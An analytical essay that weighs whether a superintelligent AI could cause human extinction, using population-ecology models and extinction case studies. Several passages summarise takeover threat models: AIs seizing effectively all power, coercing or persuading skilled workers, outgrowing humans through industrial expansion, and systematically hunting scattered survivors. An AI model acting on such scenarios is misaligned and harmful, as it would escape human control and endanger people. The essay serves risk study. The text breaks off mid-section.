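# Whether human numbers and the living world could withstand a superior artificial intelligence

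## What the dispute is about and what counts as extinction

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that outperforms humans at almost every cognitive task. Several companies are trying to build one, and researchers disagree about whether it could cause human extinction if people lost control of it. The disagreement is partly about computer science, but much of it is about how ecosystems fail, how species die out, and how human groups survive disasters. It concerns future systems more than present ones. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, though the article also mentions recent cases in which AI agents acted autonomously and maliciously.

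### The three claims

People who think extinction is plausible often start by arguing that human bodies are easy to kill and that the ecosystems and industries that feed them are easy to break. In *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed survey of what could kill everyone, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that cities would quickly become uninhabitable if power and food supply chains failed. ÓhÉigeartaigh also describes how heavily societies depend on ecosystems, but he finds it implausible that environmental decline would directly cause full extinction.

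They argue that humans are inexperienced as well as fragile, because humans have no natural predators and so no defence that a more capable opponent has ever tested. The campaign group PauseAI makes a similar point in its statement *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*. It argues that humans came to dominate the planet through intelligence and now destroy the habitats of other animals as a side effect of pursuing their own goals. It is disputed whether an AI would relate to humans as humans relate to other animals.

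The other side points out that about 8.2 billion people live on Earth, in deserts, on islands, in the Arctic and in cities. Michael Vermeer led a study of AI and extinction at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. He writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for an AI to wipe out. After the study, the team judged extinction very hard to bring about, though not impossible.

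A person can hold all three claims at once, because fragility concerns what a disaster does to the typical city dweller, while extinction depends on whether the best-placed person anywhere survives. Humans also might not keep their advantage in numbers. In *AI could defeat all of us combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with only human-level abilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources, since their operators could run many copies.

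### What might keep somebody alive

Vulnerability cannot protect people, because it means that less effort by an attacker, or a smaller accident, is enough to cause the same harm. The lack of predators is not a defence either, since a species that has never met a superior opponent has not shown whether it could survive one. Fragility could help people only indirectly, if the AI itself needed the fragile thing. An AI that ran on the public electricity grid would have a reason not to wreck it, but the protection would come from the AI's need for power.

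That leaves two candidates. Some survivors might be out of reach, or the AI might depend on people.

A catastrophe's reach matters because extinction has to be complete. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they inhabit, leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce, and unfold faster than humans could learn about the threat and respond.

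AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes that a system that killed everyone from something like today's starting point would probably doom itself, because it depends on human labour. An AI needs electricity, and people run the power stations and make the spare parts. Its specialised chips last perhaps five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to replace them is in the heads of engineers scattered over several countries. One objection is that a clever enough system could learn to do all this work alone. AI Impacts answers that it would have to practise first, and that people would notice an AI making semiconductors far more easily than they would notice it lying. The AI might instead force or persuade the skilled workers to carry on, but it would then need the cooperation of a large and widely spread workforce.

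This protection ends once there is a "self-sufficient AI population", a term used by Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She means AI systems together with the chips, power supply and robots that would let them keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. If AIs killed everyone before then, they would not survive either. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks such a population is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never exist.

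Dependence protects only the people an AI needs, and only while it needs them. They could be a small fraction of humanity. Cotra herself thinks that AIs could take over the world, in the sense of gaining control that humans could not take back, while still relying on people for physical work. The argument that dependence protects people also assumes that the AI has long-term goals and judges its own needs correctly. AI Impacts concedes that a system without such goals might have no reason to avoid destroying itself, though it would also have less reason to seize power.

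### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Writers on AI risk often use one phrase, such as "the end of humanity", for several different outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes these outcomes but does not estimate how likely any of them is. Its conceptual analysis is mainly useful for showing what one would have to prove to support each claim.

Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not be extinction. If the only survivors were too old or too isolated to have children, extinction would occur when the last of them died. Collapse is the loss of civilization's institutions and industry while people survive. Sienicki and Sienicki count it as a permanent endpoint only if the survivors can never restore enough of what they lost, and a collapse that lasts for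 centuries may still be recoverable. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human influence over the future. It requires no deaths. People could remain numerous, healthy and prosperous while AI systems made every important decision and humans had no realistic way to regain that influence.

An "existential catastrophe" covers all three. For a given AI-driven process *F*, its probability is

P(extinction or irreversible collapse or disempowerment | *F*),

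which can never be lower than P(extinction | *F*) and may be far higher. Because the outcomes can overlap, nobody can get the total by adding three separate estimates, and an estimate of existential risk is no estimate of extinction. "Global catastrophe" is looser still. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one definition that starts at 10 million deaths and another that starts at a tenth of the world's population.

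Civilization could collapse without humans going extinct, because some people can live without the things that collapse takes away. A city without food deliveries empties or starves within weeks, but in a village that grows its own food, many people survive the loss of their market, medicines and fuel. Anyone who argues that the breakdown of civilization would lead to extinction therefore needs to identify a further mechanism that would reach the survivors.

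Luisa Rodriguez, in research funded by the Forethought Foundation, looked for such a mechanism and mostly failed to find one. She defined collapse as the near-total failure of food, water, power, transport and government across the whole world for more than six months. She estimates that between one and two billion people farm for subsistence, and expects that even after a disaster that killed half of humanity, more than 50 million of them would have the skills, land and supplies to carry on. Others would live for a year or more on stocks left by the dead while they learned these skills. She also gives evidence against this optimism. The more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition were fit and well supplied, but they died slowly in an Arctic where the Inuit had lived for millennia, because they lacked the local hunting techniques. Their deaths suggest that townspeople who flee to unfamiliar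 country might not survive, but are much weaker evidence against the survival of farmers who stay where they are.

### How many people would be left

If a catastrophe kills a share *m* of a population *N*, then *N*(1 − *m*) people survive. For 8.2 billion people the figures are these:

| Share killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
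| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

Each additional nine in the death rate cuts the number of survivors to a tenth. The expected number falls below one person only at 99.99999999%. The table takes the death rate as given, so it is not a forecast, but it shows how far "almost everyone" is from "everyone".

Whether the survivors would last is a separate question. Conservation biologists use the term minimum viable population for the smallest group with a good chance of persisting for many generations. To estimate it, they choose a probability and a period, such as 99% over 1,000 years, and then simulate the population many times with random births, deaths, bad seasons and disasters. The estimate depends on the model. Small groups can die out from bad luck that a large population would survive, such as a run of early deaths, a generation with few girls or one failed harvest. Inbreeding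 adds to the danger by bringing harmful genes together.

*Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters in Wales and England, recounts an old rule of thumb that covers only genetics. Franklin proposed in 1980 that a population needs an effective size of 50 to avoid the ill effects of inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to keep enough variation to adapt in the long term. Effective size is roughly the number of breeding individuals that count genetically, and is usually well below the headcount. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook later proposed doubling both numbers, but Jamieson and Allendorf thought the original ones were sufficient.

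Estimates for humans are of the same order. Marin and Beluffi simulated groups over many generations and found that a founding party of more than 98 could reasonably survive. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* reports this result but notes that Marin and Beluffi did not consider whether so few people could do all the necessary work. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* models why the Neanderthals died out, using simulated populations that started with between 50 and 5,000 members. With inbreeding effects as strong as those observed in modern humans, only the groups of 50 risked extinction from inbreeding and chance.

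Rodriguez settles on 100 to 1,000 people. Vermeer, in Scientific American, says that "a few thousand" could eventually revive the species, the figure that recurs in the debate about AI. It is cautious compared with the human simulations, and close to the median of about 4,200 that Traill, Bradshaw and Brook found when they pooled published estimates for vertebrates. Some forecasting studies count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, whatever happens to them afterwards.

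On any of these figures, the 8,200 people in the last row of the table would be enough, provided that they lived together. If they were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, each band would have some 180,000 square kilometres, more than the area of England and Wales, and no band would be viable alone. Partly for such reasons, Rodriguez guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 99.999% and 99.9999% mortality. This is a rough guess, as she says she spent about an hour on whether scattered survivors could find one another.

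Dispersal also has an advantage. If *k* separate groups survive, and each has an independent probability *p* of dying out, the probability that they all die out is *p*^*k*. Rodriguez assumes 8 million survivors and a very pessimistic *p* of 99%. If they live in 800 groups of 10,000, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it is 45%, and with eight groups of a million it is 92%, though a 99% chance of everyone in a group of a million dying is much less plausible.

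The weak point is independence, as Rodriguez acknowledges. Let there be a probability *q* of some common cause that destroys every group, and the chance of extinction becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*^*k*.

If *q* is 10%, the result cannot fall below 10%, however many groups there are. Rodriguez mostly considers droughts, local epidemics and failed harvests, which strike some regions and miss others. She sets aside the possibility of a second global catastrophe. An AI that kept looking for survivors would be a common threat to all the groups, so her calculation gives good reason to expect humanity to survive a single catastrophe, but much less reason to expect it to survive a persistent opponent.

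### Could it, would it, or would people die by accident

Vermeer's team asked only whether an AI could succeed if it tried to kill everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that this was the wrong test. Conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had won control by similar means could bring about extinction later, by any method and at any speed. This is a fair answer to the argument from numbers, which is about how hard it is to kill people who are still free to hide and resist. But someone must now show that an AI could gain that control and keep it, and the Observatory admits that its account of how this might happen is speculative.

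In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt supposes that AIs acting against their developers' intentions have already seized effectively all power. In that case, he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% and expects about half of all people to die on average. The largest part of the 25% comes from industrial growth, in which factories, mines and power plants spread until they destroy the conditions for human life, and the AIs in charge have too little reason to stop them. Only a small part comes from AIs that actively want people dead. Greenblatt does not go higher than 25% because he reckons that sparing people would delay the expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month, so even a faint preference for human survival might be enough for the AIs to do it. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and the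 numbers are best read as a way of laying out his reasoning.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that people would die in this incidental way. He argues that they would fight back unless they had lost all power almost at once, so he expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. The disagreement matters for the argument from numbers because remoteness protects people well against an attacker who has to find them one settlement at a time, but very little if the oceans boil.

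## When mathematical ecology lets a population fall to zero

Whether remoteness would protect people depends on how the danger to each survivor changes as the others die. Ecologists have studied this question for about a century, using equations for how predators, diseases and competitors reduce a population. In the simplest models of predators and diseases, the victims survive because whatever kills them also depends on them. Without that dependence, the population in the same equations can fall to zero.

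### Predators that starve first

In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra separately arrived at the same pair of equations for a predator and its prey. If *H* is the number of prey and *P* the number of predators, then

d*H*/d*t* = *rH* − *bHP*

d*P*/d*t* = *cbHP* − *δP*

Here *r* is the rate at which the prey would multiply if nothing ate them, *b* measures how readily a predator finds and kills them, *c* is the number of new predators each kill supports, and *δ* is the predators' death rate. The product *HP* represents meetings between predators and prey. *Data science and the art of modelling* (2020) recounts that Volterra reached it by analogy with the physics of gases, treating meetings between big and small fish like collisions between atoms. The big fish eat the small fish in some of these meetings.

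The prey survive because the predators run out of food first. When there are fewer than *δ*/(*cb*) prey, predators die faster than they breed, and once fewer than *r*/*b* predators remain, the prey recover. In the original equations the two populations rise and fall in endless cycles, and the prey can dwindle to a fraction of one animal before recovering. A real population cannot recover from less than one animal, so the equations do not guarantee survival.

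The cycles die away if the prey also have an upper limit *K* to their numbers. Seno (2025), in *Persistent prey species in the Lotka–Volterra apparent competition system*, proves that the populations then always settle to steady sizes. With a single prey species, either both species persist or only the predator dies out. The predator persists only if *cbK*/*δ*, the most offspring a predator can leave in its lifetime, exceeds one. In a model of mammals of different sizes, *Bioenergetic trophic trade‐offs determine mass‐dependent extinction thresholds across the Cenozoic* likewise finds that small predators limited to one prey species die out while the prey remain.

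### Predators with another source of food

A subsidised predator has other food, so its numbers hold up when one prey species becomes rare. Seno mainly studies a predator that several prey species share. The prey species never meet, but each harms the others by feeding the predator, an effect that the ecologist Robert Holt named apparent competition. A prey species dies out when the number of predators, *P*, settles at or above *r*/*b* for that species. The share of the prey that the predators kill per unit of time, *bP*, is then at least as large as *r*, the fastest rate at which the prey can multiply.

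Slow breeders die out first. In one of Seno's numerical examples, six prey species are equally easy to catch, but the fastest breeder multiplies ten times as fast as the slowest, so the slowest can withstand only a tenth as many predators. *An Emerging Infectious Disease Triggering Large-Scale Hyperpredation* uses "hyperpredation" to mean the extra pressure on a secondary prey when an abundant main prey has raised the number of predators, or when the main prey suddenly becomes scarce.

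An AI that ran on electricity and had no need of people would be an extreme case of a subsidised predator, because its numbers would not fall at all as people became rare. With *P* constant and *k* written for the kill rate *bP*, the first equation has the solution

*H*(*t*) = *H*(0) e^((*r* − *k*)*t*),

and the population shrinks towards zero whenever *k* is greater than *r*.

Suppose that an attacker kills 10% of the world's 8.2 billion people a year and the survivors' numbers regrow at 3% a year, which is faster than world population has ever grown. Treated as continuous rates, these give a net decline of 7% a year. The population drops below 5,000, the level that some forecasters count as extinction, after ln(8,200,000,000/5,000)/0.07, or about 204 years. Ten times as many people would last only ln(10)/0.07 years longer, which is about 33. Other kill rates give these results:

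| Killed per year | Years until fewer than 5,000 remain | Extra years with ten times as many people |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | never | – |
| 5% | 716 | 115 |
| 10% | 204 | 33 |
| 20% | 84 | 14 |
| 50% | 30 | 5 |

Nobody has a measurement to base the kill rate on, so the table is not a forecast. It does show that a large population only delays extinction. Whether extinction happens depends on whether the attacker kills people faster than they can replace their losses.

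### Machines that need people for repairs

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, built a population model in which AI systems can resemble either kind of predator. The AIs multiply from one training cycle to the next. Now and then a shock, such as a failure in the software or hardware that all the copies share, destroys every copy that nobody restores. People restore some copies and favour those that have helped them, and the AIs may also have some ability to restore themselves. If *f* is the share of AI activity that helps people, the human population grows at the rate

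*γ* + *Λ*[*fβ*₊ − (1 − *f*)*β*₋],

where *γ* is the growth rate without any AI, *β*₊ and *β*₋ are the strengths of the help and the harm, and *Λ* rises with the number of AIs per person.

If *Λ* can grow without limit, people need *f* to exceed *β*₋/(*β*₊ + *β*₋), which is one third when the harm is half as strong as the help. Natural selection among the AIs may favour a smaller share, because helping people uses up resources. When the only reward for helping is restoration after a shock, the favoured share cannot exceed the chance of a shock in each cycle divided by the fraction of an AI's resources that helping uses. If shocks occur in 2% of cycles and helping uses 10% of an AI's resources, the favoured share is at most 20%.

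Human numbers would then fall, and what happened next would depend on who repaired the AIs. If only people can repair them, a smaller human population makes fewer repairs, later shocks reduce AI numbers more, and the harm to people eases. Lo and Zhao prove that human numbers cannot tend to zero in this case, as long as there is an upper limit on the harm AI can do to each person. In one of their simulations, the AI population collapsed, the human population recovered, and the AIs began to multiply again, much as in predator-prey cycles.

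This protection requires no foresight from the AIs. AI Impacts' argument from dependence relies on a system judging its own needs correctly, whereas here AIs that have destroyed their repairers fail at the next shock. But the proof does not rule out a fall to a few dozen people, from which a real population might not recover.

AIs that can restore themselves need not wait for people to do it. When Lo and Zhao also let them outgrow humanity unaided, the outcome depended on chance. They ran 1,000 random sequences of shocks from one starting point, and in 52% of them the helpful share rose high enough within ten human generations to keep human numbers growing. Early shocks favoured people because they held the AIs back while the human population, and with it the capacity for repair, was still increasing. The 52% depends on the parameters they chose. Their model contains no strategic reasoning,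 and they call its thresholds theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts.

### How hard it is to find the last survivors

A constant kill rate of 10% a year assumes that each person faces the same risk when a thousand people remain as when billions do. An attacker who could instead kill 820 million people every year, however few remained, would kill everyone in 12 years, even with 3% annual regrowth. If survivors become harder to find as their numbers fall, the attacker may never kill them all.

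Ecologists describe these possibilities with the functional response, the relation between how abundant prey are and how many each predator kills. In a Type II response, the predator needs time to handle each catch, so its kills level off when prey are plentiful. Each animal's risk of being killed therefore rises as the prey population shrinks, because the deaths are spread over fewer animals. According to *Predation on an Upper Trophic Marine Predator, the Steller Sea Lion*, this response should make the decline accelerate at low numbers and may end in extinction. In a Type III response, the predator increasingly turns to other prey when its target becomes scarce, and a remnant survives.

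A small change to the earlier example shows how. Let the kill rate be 10% × *N*/(*N* + *h*), where *N* is the number of people left and *h* is the number at which hiding has halved the danger. The population stops falling when this rate equals the 3% regrowth, which happens at

*N* = 3*h*/7.

If *h* is one million, about 430,000 people persist indefinitely. If *h* is 1,000, about 430 do, which is within the range that Rodriguez thinks might be enough, though only if they live close enough together to form a community. Nobody survives if hiding can't lower the kill rate far enough. If even the best-hidden people faced a kill rate of 4% a year, their numbers would keep falling by 1% a year until nobody was left.

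A Type III response may not describe an AI. *Functional Responses of Three Insect Predators to Plutella xylostella Across Developmental Stages*, a study of insects that eat the diamondback moth, found mostly Type II responses and suggests that the Type III cases may have arisen because some predators became better at catching prey after repeated encounters. On that account, scarce prey are safer because the predator has had little practice catching them. In other species, they are safer because the predator prefers easier food. An AI that kept records and wanted everyone dead would have neither limitation. But survivors in caves or on remote islands would still be physically harder to reach.

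Other food can also help the prey. *Influence of quantity of additional food in achieving biological conservation* explains that conservationists sometimes feed predators to draw them away from an endangered species, although careless feeding can backfire. If an AI killed people only when they were in its way, the resources that kept it running might likewise draw it away from them.

### Epidemics that burn out and epidemics that do not

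A disease that infects only one species has the same weakness as a specialist predator. Its basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. The simplest models assume that contacts are proportional to the number of people around, so an infected person meets fewer others as the population shrinks. With an R0 of 3, each case infects fewer than one other person once two thirds of the population have caught the disease. The epidemic then declines, though it infects many more people on the way down. The share *s* who never catch it satisfies

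*s* = e^(−R0(1 − *s*)),

which for an R0 of 3 gives about 6%, or 490 million of 8.2 billion people. With an R0 of 5 it is about 0.7%, or 57 million. These people escape even if the disease kills everyone it infects.

The result changes if each person keeps meeting the same number of people however many have died. Let *S* be the number of healthy people and *I* the number infected, all of whom die. If an infected person would infect others at rate *β* when all their contacts are healthy, and dies at rate *γ*, then the ratio *I*/*S* grows at the constant rate *β* − *γ*. When *β* is greater than *γ*, a growing share of each survivor's contacts are infected, and *S* falls towards zero.

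Real contacts lie between the two assumptions. *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling* reports that blood tests for a range of human infections are roughly consistent with an R0 that does not vary with population size, which favours constant contacts, though the evidence is hard to interpret. But those tests come from functioning societies. Contacts cannot stay constant until a population dies out, because a family on an island that nobody visits has no outside contacts, and people who hear of a fatal disease avoid one another.

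The simplest models predict that a parasite dies out before its host. *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction* (de Castro and Bolker, 2005), the classic review of the subject, examines what allows exceptions. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) lists three conditions from that review. The host population may be so small that it dies out by chance. A second host species may tolerate the infection and keep passing it on, acting as a reservoir that sustains the disease as other food sustains a subsidised predator. Or transmission may not depend on density, as with sexually transmitted infections and those that insects carry. De Castro and Bolker found that field studies most often cited small populations and reservoirs.

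Diseases have helped eliminate some animal species, but usually alongside other causes. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, an article on a contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils, says that its authors knew of no pathogen confined to one host that had driven that host entirely to extinction. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds because, as McCallum and colleagues point out, traces of a disease are hard to find once its host is gone. The models give good reason to expect that some humans would survive a single natural epidemic, but less reason if something keeps reintroducing the infection, as a reservoir does and a hostile AI might.

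### Competitors that leave no room

People could also die out without anyone hunting them, if AI systems and their machinery took up the land, energy and water on which people live. The standard model of competition, which *Coevolution Based Adaptive Monte Carlo Localization (CEAMCL)* borrows from ecology for a method of locating robots, is

d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁(1 − (*N*₁ + *α*₁₂*N*₂)/*K*₁)

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂(1 − (*N*₂ + *α*₂₁*N*₁)/*K*₂)

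Each *K* is the number that the environment could support if the other competitor were absent, and *α*₂₁ is the number of members of the second population that one member of the first displaces. The first population excludes the second, whatever their starting numbers, if

*α*₂₁*K*₁ > *K*₂ and *K*₁ > *α*₁₂*K*₂.

The first inequality means that the first population, once it has grown to its limit, leaves no room for the second. The second inequality means that the first population can grow from small numbers even when the second is at its limit. If both inequalities are reversed, the second population wins. If only the first is reversed, the two coexist, and if only the second is reversed, whichever has the head start wins.

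Suppose the Earth could support either ten billion people or one billion units of AI industry. Each unit displaces 20 people, and each person displaces a twentieth of a unit. At full size, the industry would use enough resources to support 20 billion people, and the human population would shrink to zero. If each unit displaced only five people because it drew mostly on resources that people do not need, the numbers would settle at about 6.7 billion people and 0.67 billion units.

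The growth rates *r*₁ and *r*₂ determine how quickly exclusion happens, but they do not appear in the condition for it. The current population of eight billion people matters only in the case where a head start decides the outcome. Greenblatt's worry about industrial growth rests on this arithmetic. Exclusion does not require a wish to harm anyone, but it does require the AI industry to keep growing to its physical limit and to compete for the same things that people need. An AI that chose to stop earlier, or to reserve some land for people, would in effect have a smaller *K*₁.

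### When small numbers become a danger in themselves

In most of these models a small population grows at its fastest percentage rate, because nothing crowds it. Real populations sometimes do the opposite. An Allee effect is a fall in growth when individuals are scarce, and a strong one turns growth negative below some threshold *A*. A simple equation for it is

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(*N*/*A* − 1)(1 − *N*/*K*).

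Above *A* the population grows towards *K*, and below *A* it shrinks to zero even if nothing is attacking it. *Influence of Allee effect on the spatiotemporal behavior* lists several causes of this effect, including the loss of cooperative defence and feeding, and calls difficulty finding a mate the most pervasive. Deredec and Courchamp stress that such effects make small host populations prone to extinction even without a parasite.

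A predator or an epidemic can therefore cause extinction even if it leaves survivors, provided it pushes the population below *A* before dying out itself. For people, as with the scattered bands of ten, the threshold applies to each isolated group rather than to the world total. Nobody has measured it for survivors of a global disaster, and it depends on skills as well as the availability of partners. A band without a midwife or anyone who can farm may shrink at a size where an experienced community would not.

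A small population can also die out by chance, even if it grows on average. Suppose that each individual has a 4% chance of producing a child in a given year and a 3% chance of dying. In the standard model of random births and deaths, the probability that a group of *n* eventually dies out is (3/4)^*n*, which is about 6% for ten individuals and less than one in a million for 50.

The model leaves out the need for mates and treats each death as independent of the others. But a drought or a hard winter hits the whole group in the same year, so adding members does much less to reduce the risk of extinction.

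### Refuges that fail together

A refuge is a place whose inhabitants could survive a disaster that kills people elsewhere. The calculation for scattered groups of survivors applies to refuges too. If 100 independent refuges each have only a 10% chance of surviving, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^100, or roughly one in 38,000.

Add a 5% chance of a common-cause failure, a single event that defeats them all, and the total rises to

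0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00003,

which is still about 5%. Once there are about 35 refuges, halving the chance of the common cause would reduce the risk by more than any number of extra refuges.

Independence can also fail because people are unsure how good their refuges are. Suppose there is an even chance that the attacker has no way to find underground shelters, in which case each has a 20% chance of surviving, and an even chance that it can find them all. The average chance for each refuge is 10%, as before, but the chance that all 100 fail is now 50%, because the same unknown fact affects every shelter. Adding refuges with different weaknesses would help more than adding more of the same kind.

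Isolation also carries a risk. McCallum and colleagues note that many of the extinctions involving disease happened on islands, where populations are small and have had little exposure to pathogens from elsewhere. An island refuge may avoid an epidemic for years and then suffer badly when the first infected visitor arrives.

Lo and Zhao assume that AIs can also fail together if they are copies with the same software and infrastructure. In their model, this is why the AIs need anyone to restore them. A million identical copies might be no better protected against a design fault than a single copy.

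### Planning and adaptation

Volterra's model has fish meeting at random, whereas an artificial intelligence could plan its search, and this difference matters most when few people are left. A searcher who picked places at random until the total area examined equalled the area of the world would still miss about 37% of it, because it would examine some places more than once. A searcher who used a map to avoid repeats could cover the whole world with the same amount of searching, and would miss no one if it recognised people whenever it saw them. The long tail of survivors in the constant-rate example therefore comes partly from assuming that the attacker does not keep track of where it has already looked.

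*A New Lotka-Volterra Model of Competition With Strategic Aggression* (2020) takes two populations that compete for resources and adds losses from clashes between them. In the ordinary competition equations, according to the paper, the product of the two population sizes represents the probability of a meeting. An aggressor who seeks out the other population does not depend on chance meetings, and can cause losses that do not shrink as the victims become fewer. A population attacked this way can reach zero in a finite time instead of approaching it for ever.

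People would also adapt. They could scatter, hide, quarantine themselves or attack the power stations the AI relied on. In the predator equations, these measures lower *b* or raise *δ*. An attacker that learned would raise *b* and lower *δ*. Neither change has a natural limit, so we cannot tell from the equations who would win without further assumptions about how quickly each side improves.

These models can show how much time people would have. If the survivors reduced the kill rate below their rate of regrowth while enough of them remained in one place, they would recover. At an initial kill rate of 10% a year, they would have about two centuries to do this, and at 50% a year, about 30 years. A catastrophe that killed nearly everyone within weeks would leave people no time to learn how, and their survival would depend on where they already were and what they had stored.

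## Species that died out and species that resisted removal

In these equations, a large population delays extinction but does not prevent it if the pressure on its members never eases. The history of real species is a partial test of this result. Some of the most numerous animals ever recorded disappeared within a few decades, while rats and mosquitoes have survived long and expensive efforts to get rid of them.

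Fossils give the broadest evidence on whether a wide geographic range protects a species. Payne and Finnegan (2007), in *The effect of geographic range on extinction risk during background and mass extinction*, compared groups of seabed animals over about 500 million years. They found that widespread groups survived better than local ones for most of that time, even after allowing for differences in abundance. The advantage was smaller than expected in the mass extinctions, perhaps because those disturbances affected similar animals worldwide at once.

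### The passenger pigeon

Between 3 and 5 billion passenger pigeons lived in North America before the species declined in the 19th century, according to *Natural selection shaped the rise and fall of passenger pigeon genomic diversity* (2017), a genetic study by Gemma Murray and colleagues. The last known bird died at Cincinnati Zoo in 1914. By then the species had probably been extinct in the wild for more than a decade, and nobody had claimed the cash rewards offered for evidence of a wild pigeon.

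The usual explanation for the passenger pigeon's extinction is hunting. Railways and the telegraph created a national market for pigeon meat in the middle of the nineteenth century, and professional hunters killed birds at their nesting colonies and drove others off their nests. But hunters should have lost interest as colonies became rare and hard to find. The ecologist Enrique Bucher therefore proposed in 1992 that the loss of forest mattered more. The pigeons fed on acorns and beech nuts, which trees produce in large amounts only in some years, so the flocks had to search a huge area for a good crop.

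In *Present-day risk assessment would have predicted the extinction of the passenger pigeon*, Stanton (2014) tested these explanations together. She built 6,000 versions of a population model covering 1800 to 1900, each with different assumptions about breeding, hunting, forest clearance and disturbance at the nests, and ran each version 1,000 times. Commercial hunting in her model declined as the birds became scarce, consistent with the objection, but hunting was still the main cause of the extinction, and habitat loss contributed.

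Her result depends on rough historical estimates of how many birds hunters took. It also explains the collapse better than the final disappearance, because she counted the species as effectively extinct once fewer than 1,000 females remained. She expected an Allee effect below that point but had no data to model it. *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer*, which uses the pigeon as an analogy for shrinking tumours, describes how such an effect could have worked. The birds relied on large flocks to escape predators and to find food and nesting sites. As the flocks shrank, each bird was in more danger, which made the flocks shrink further. If so, the species could have died out even if hunters never found the last pigeons. Nobody studied the last flocks closely enough to confirm this.

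Geneticists disagree about whether the species was already unstable before commercial hunting. *Drastic population fluctuations explain the rapid extinction of the passenger pigeon* (2014) combined DNA from old specimens with models of the birds' habitat, and concluded that their numbers had risen and fallen sharply long before the hunt. Hunting could then have done more harm during a natural low. Murray and colleagues instead found, from the mitochondrial genomes of 41 birds, that the effective population had been stable for 20,000 years, at around 13 million. They attributed the species' low genetic diversity to natural selection, which works very efficiently in large populations, rather than to a crash in numbers.

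The disagreement affects how much we can infer about other species from the pigeon. It was an unusual case if its numbers naturally swung between extremes. But if Murray and colleagues are right, a huge and stable population collapsed within a few decades. Their method averages over many generations, so it cannot rule out brief swings.

The passenger pigeon's abundance made the danger harder to see. Stanton applied modern criteria for threatened species to simulated populations and found that the pigeon would have qualified for decades before it died out. It would have qualified because of its rate of decline, while it was still plentiful.

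### The Rocky Mountain locust

The Rocky Mountain locust was even more numerous. In 1875 a swarm took five days to pass over Plattsmouth, Nebraska. Albert Child, an observer, estimated that it covered 198,000 square miles. He calculated its length from the insects' speed and the time they took to pass, and telegraphed nearby towns to learn its width.

Estimates of the number of locusts in the swarm vary enormously. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood, writing in High Country News in 2003, gave 10 billion and compared it with the human population. That figure cannot be right if the area is even roughly correct, because it would mean one locust for every 50 square metres, far too few to darken the sky. *Days of the Locust* (Serlin and Lockwood, 2007) gives 3.5 trillion, or about seven per square metre. Lockwood dates the last living specimen to 1902, on the Canadian prairie, although another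 record lists three from Colorado in 1904.

Settlers fought the locust swarms with fire, flooding and dynamite but made no lasting difference. Lockwood argues that they then destroyed the species by accident. Between outbreaks, the locusts retreated to river valleys in Wyoming and Montana, where settlers also found the best farmland. The settlers ploughed and flooded the soil that held the eggs, and their cattle trampled the banks. Estimates of the permanent breeding area range from 3 to 3,000 square miles, and even the highest is under 2% of the area of the 1875 swarm.

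Lockwood's hypothesis fits the timing and explains how a small number of farmers could eliminate an insect that ranged from Canada to Mexico. He was not satisfied with the older explanations, which blamed the loss of the bison, fewer prairie fires and a changing climate. But his evidence is circumstantial, since nobody was counting locusts in the valleys when they disappeared. Some entomologists also doubted that the locust had gone extinct, and suspected that it was the swarming form of a grasshopper that still exists. *A DNA investigation into the mysterious disappearance of the Rocky Mountain grasshopper* (2004) tested this with museum specimens and 400-year-old remains from glaciers. Its results supported the view that the locust was a separate species, and showed no sign of a genetic bottleneck before it disappeared.

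A species can therefore range over a continent and still depend on one small area. Lockwood says the locust ate at least 50 kinds of plants, and leather and wool when those ran out. Its numbers and varied diet did not help once its eggs were no longer safe.

Ploughing does not always have this effect. *Distribution Patterns of Grasshoppers and Their Kin over the Eurasian Steppes* reports that farming reduced or eliminated many populations of the Moroccan locust in south-eastern Europe. By the end of the 20th century, a specialist thought further upsurges in Crimea and the North Caucasus extremely unlikely, but serious outbreaks occurred after 2011.

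### Humans as predators

The pigeon hunters had other food and other work, which made them subsidised predators. *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators* (Darimont, Fox and colleagues, 2015) compares people in general with wild predators, using 2,125 estimates of the share of a land mammal or sea fish population killed each year. People killed adult prey at median rates up to 14 times those of other predators.

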